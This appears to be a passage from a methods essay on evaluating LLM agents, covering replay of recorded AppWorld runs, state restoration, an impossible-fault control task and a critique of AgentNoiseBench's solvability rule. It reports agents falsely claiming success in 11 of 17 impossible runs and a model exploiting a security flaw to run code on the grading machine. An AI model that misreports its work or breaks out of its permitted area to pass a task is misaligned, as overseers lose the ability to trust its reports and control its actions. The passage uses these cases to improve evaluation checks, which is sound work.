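To run a solution from the state after a fault, the experimenter usually has to rebuild that state by repeating the recorded actions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well this works in an old version of AppWorld. From an archive of 147 runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they re-executed the recorded code of all 71 failed runs without calling the model.

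Liu and Lu replayed each run four times, twice with the declared settings and twice with the software also resetting the random number generator before every step, for 284 attempts in total. They accepted a run under a given condition only if both replays under that condition reproduced the printed outputs, the database changes and the final verdict with its test counts. They also calculated how many runs would pass with fewer requirements.

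| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

(The remaining run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.)

The gap between the two settings shrinks from 26 runs to four when the outputs don't have to match. With the declared settings, 25 of the 29 rejected runs differed in the printed expiry times of login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. The other four had matching outputs and verdicts but different data in the phone application's database. A matching verdict is weak evidence of a faithful replay here, because all of these runs had failed and runs can fail in many different ways.

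A replay that passes every check can still lack something a repair needs. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. Its replay with the declared settings created 20 different tokens, while the replay with resets produced the same token each time. Both passed all three checks because the program printed only the first token.

Liu and Lu then added a short program that logs out using the latest token and tries to edit a playlist using the first. With the declared settings, the edit succeeded. With resets, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the edit failed. A repair that depended on the first token would therefore look possible from one copy but not the other. They wrote the program to expose this difference, and it doesn't show how often real repairs would be affected.

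Repeating the restoration doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states whose digital fingerprints were identical. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the continuation of the original run in 9 states in one comparison and 20 in another. After the researchers also restored the position in the random number sequence, all 24 matched the original run.

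An experimenter should therefore compare a restored copy with the live run, preferably by continuing both with the same actions. Two restored copies may match each other only because both omit the same part of the state. If the environment allows it, the experimenter can avoid this problem by running the solution in the live environment immediately after the fault.

### A fault that no agent can repair

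A task known to be impossible is useful for testing the scoring. An example is the database fault in *Incident-Arena*, which a hidden process keeps restoring.

Agents falsely reported success in 11 of 17 runs on this version, although the same model configuration repaired the fault in all 17 runs of the ordinary version. For this test, the scoring software accepted a report of success as a correct diagnosis, so only the checks on the running system could reject a false claim, and they rejected all 11.

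If any of the false claims had passed, the experimenters would have known the checks were wrong. An ordinary failed task can't provide this test, because an unexpected pass might come from a repair nobody had thought of. The result is evidence about the scoring, but 11 cases are too few to rule out an occasional error.

The control also depends on the agent being unable to reach the process that restores the fault. Earlier in the benchmark's development, Claude Opus 5 used a security flaw to run its own code on the machine that graded the task. If an agent could stop the hidden process in the same way, it could repair the fault, though not by permitted actions. Recording every attempt to leave the agent's permitted area would help experimenters distinguish such repairs from permitted ones.

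### A solvability rule without a published test

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, state that their faults never make a task unsolvable. They tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported that accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% when they altered user messages or tool responses. They attribute the failures to the agents on the grounds that every task still has a solution.

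A language model writes the alterations. The researchers adjust its instructions, $\theta$, to do as much harm as possible to a reference agent such as OpenAI's o3, subject to a rule:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \text{harm}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{solvable}(\theta) = 1.$$

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decide whether a task is solvable, and it reports no audit of the altered tasks. This matters more than it would for random faults. The easiest way to harm the reference agent is to remove the answer, so if the solvability rule has a gap, the optimization is likely to select faults that make the task unsolvable.

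The rule would have to check whether the agent can still get the correct answer. For example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the true answer is one. If the altered response leaves out the cabin class but still gives the number of suitcases, the agent can answer. If the response instead gives the number as three, the task is solvable only if another permitted action, such as repeating the lookup, would return the correct number. If every source gives three, reporting three is not a mistake by the agent.

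The missing check also makes the benchmark's result on timing harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues divided runs into early, middle and late stages and found that most models did worst when the alterations came in the middle. They suggest that agents at that stage have become more decisive and accept bad data more readily. But alterations in the middle may also be the most likely to remove information that the agent can't get again. The researchers could separate these explanations by running a solution from each altered state and comparing the stages only on tasks where it succeeds.
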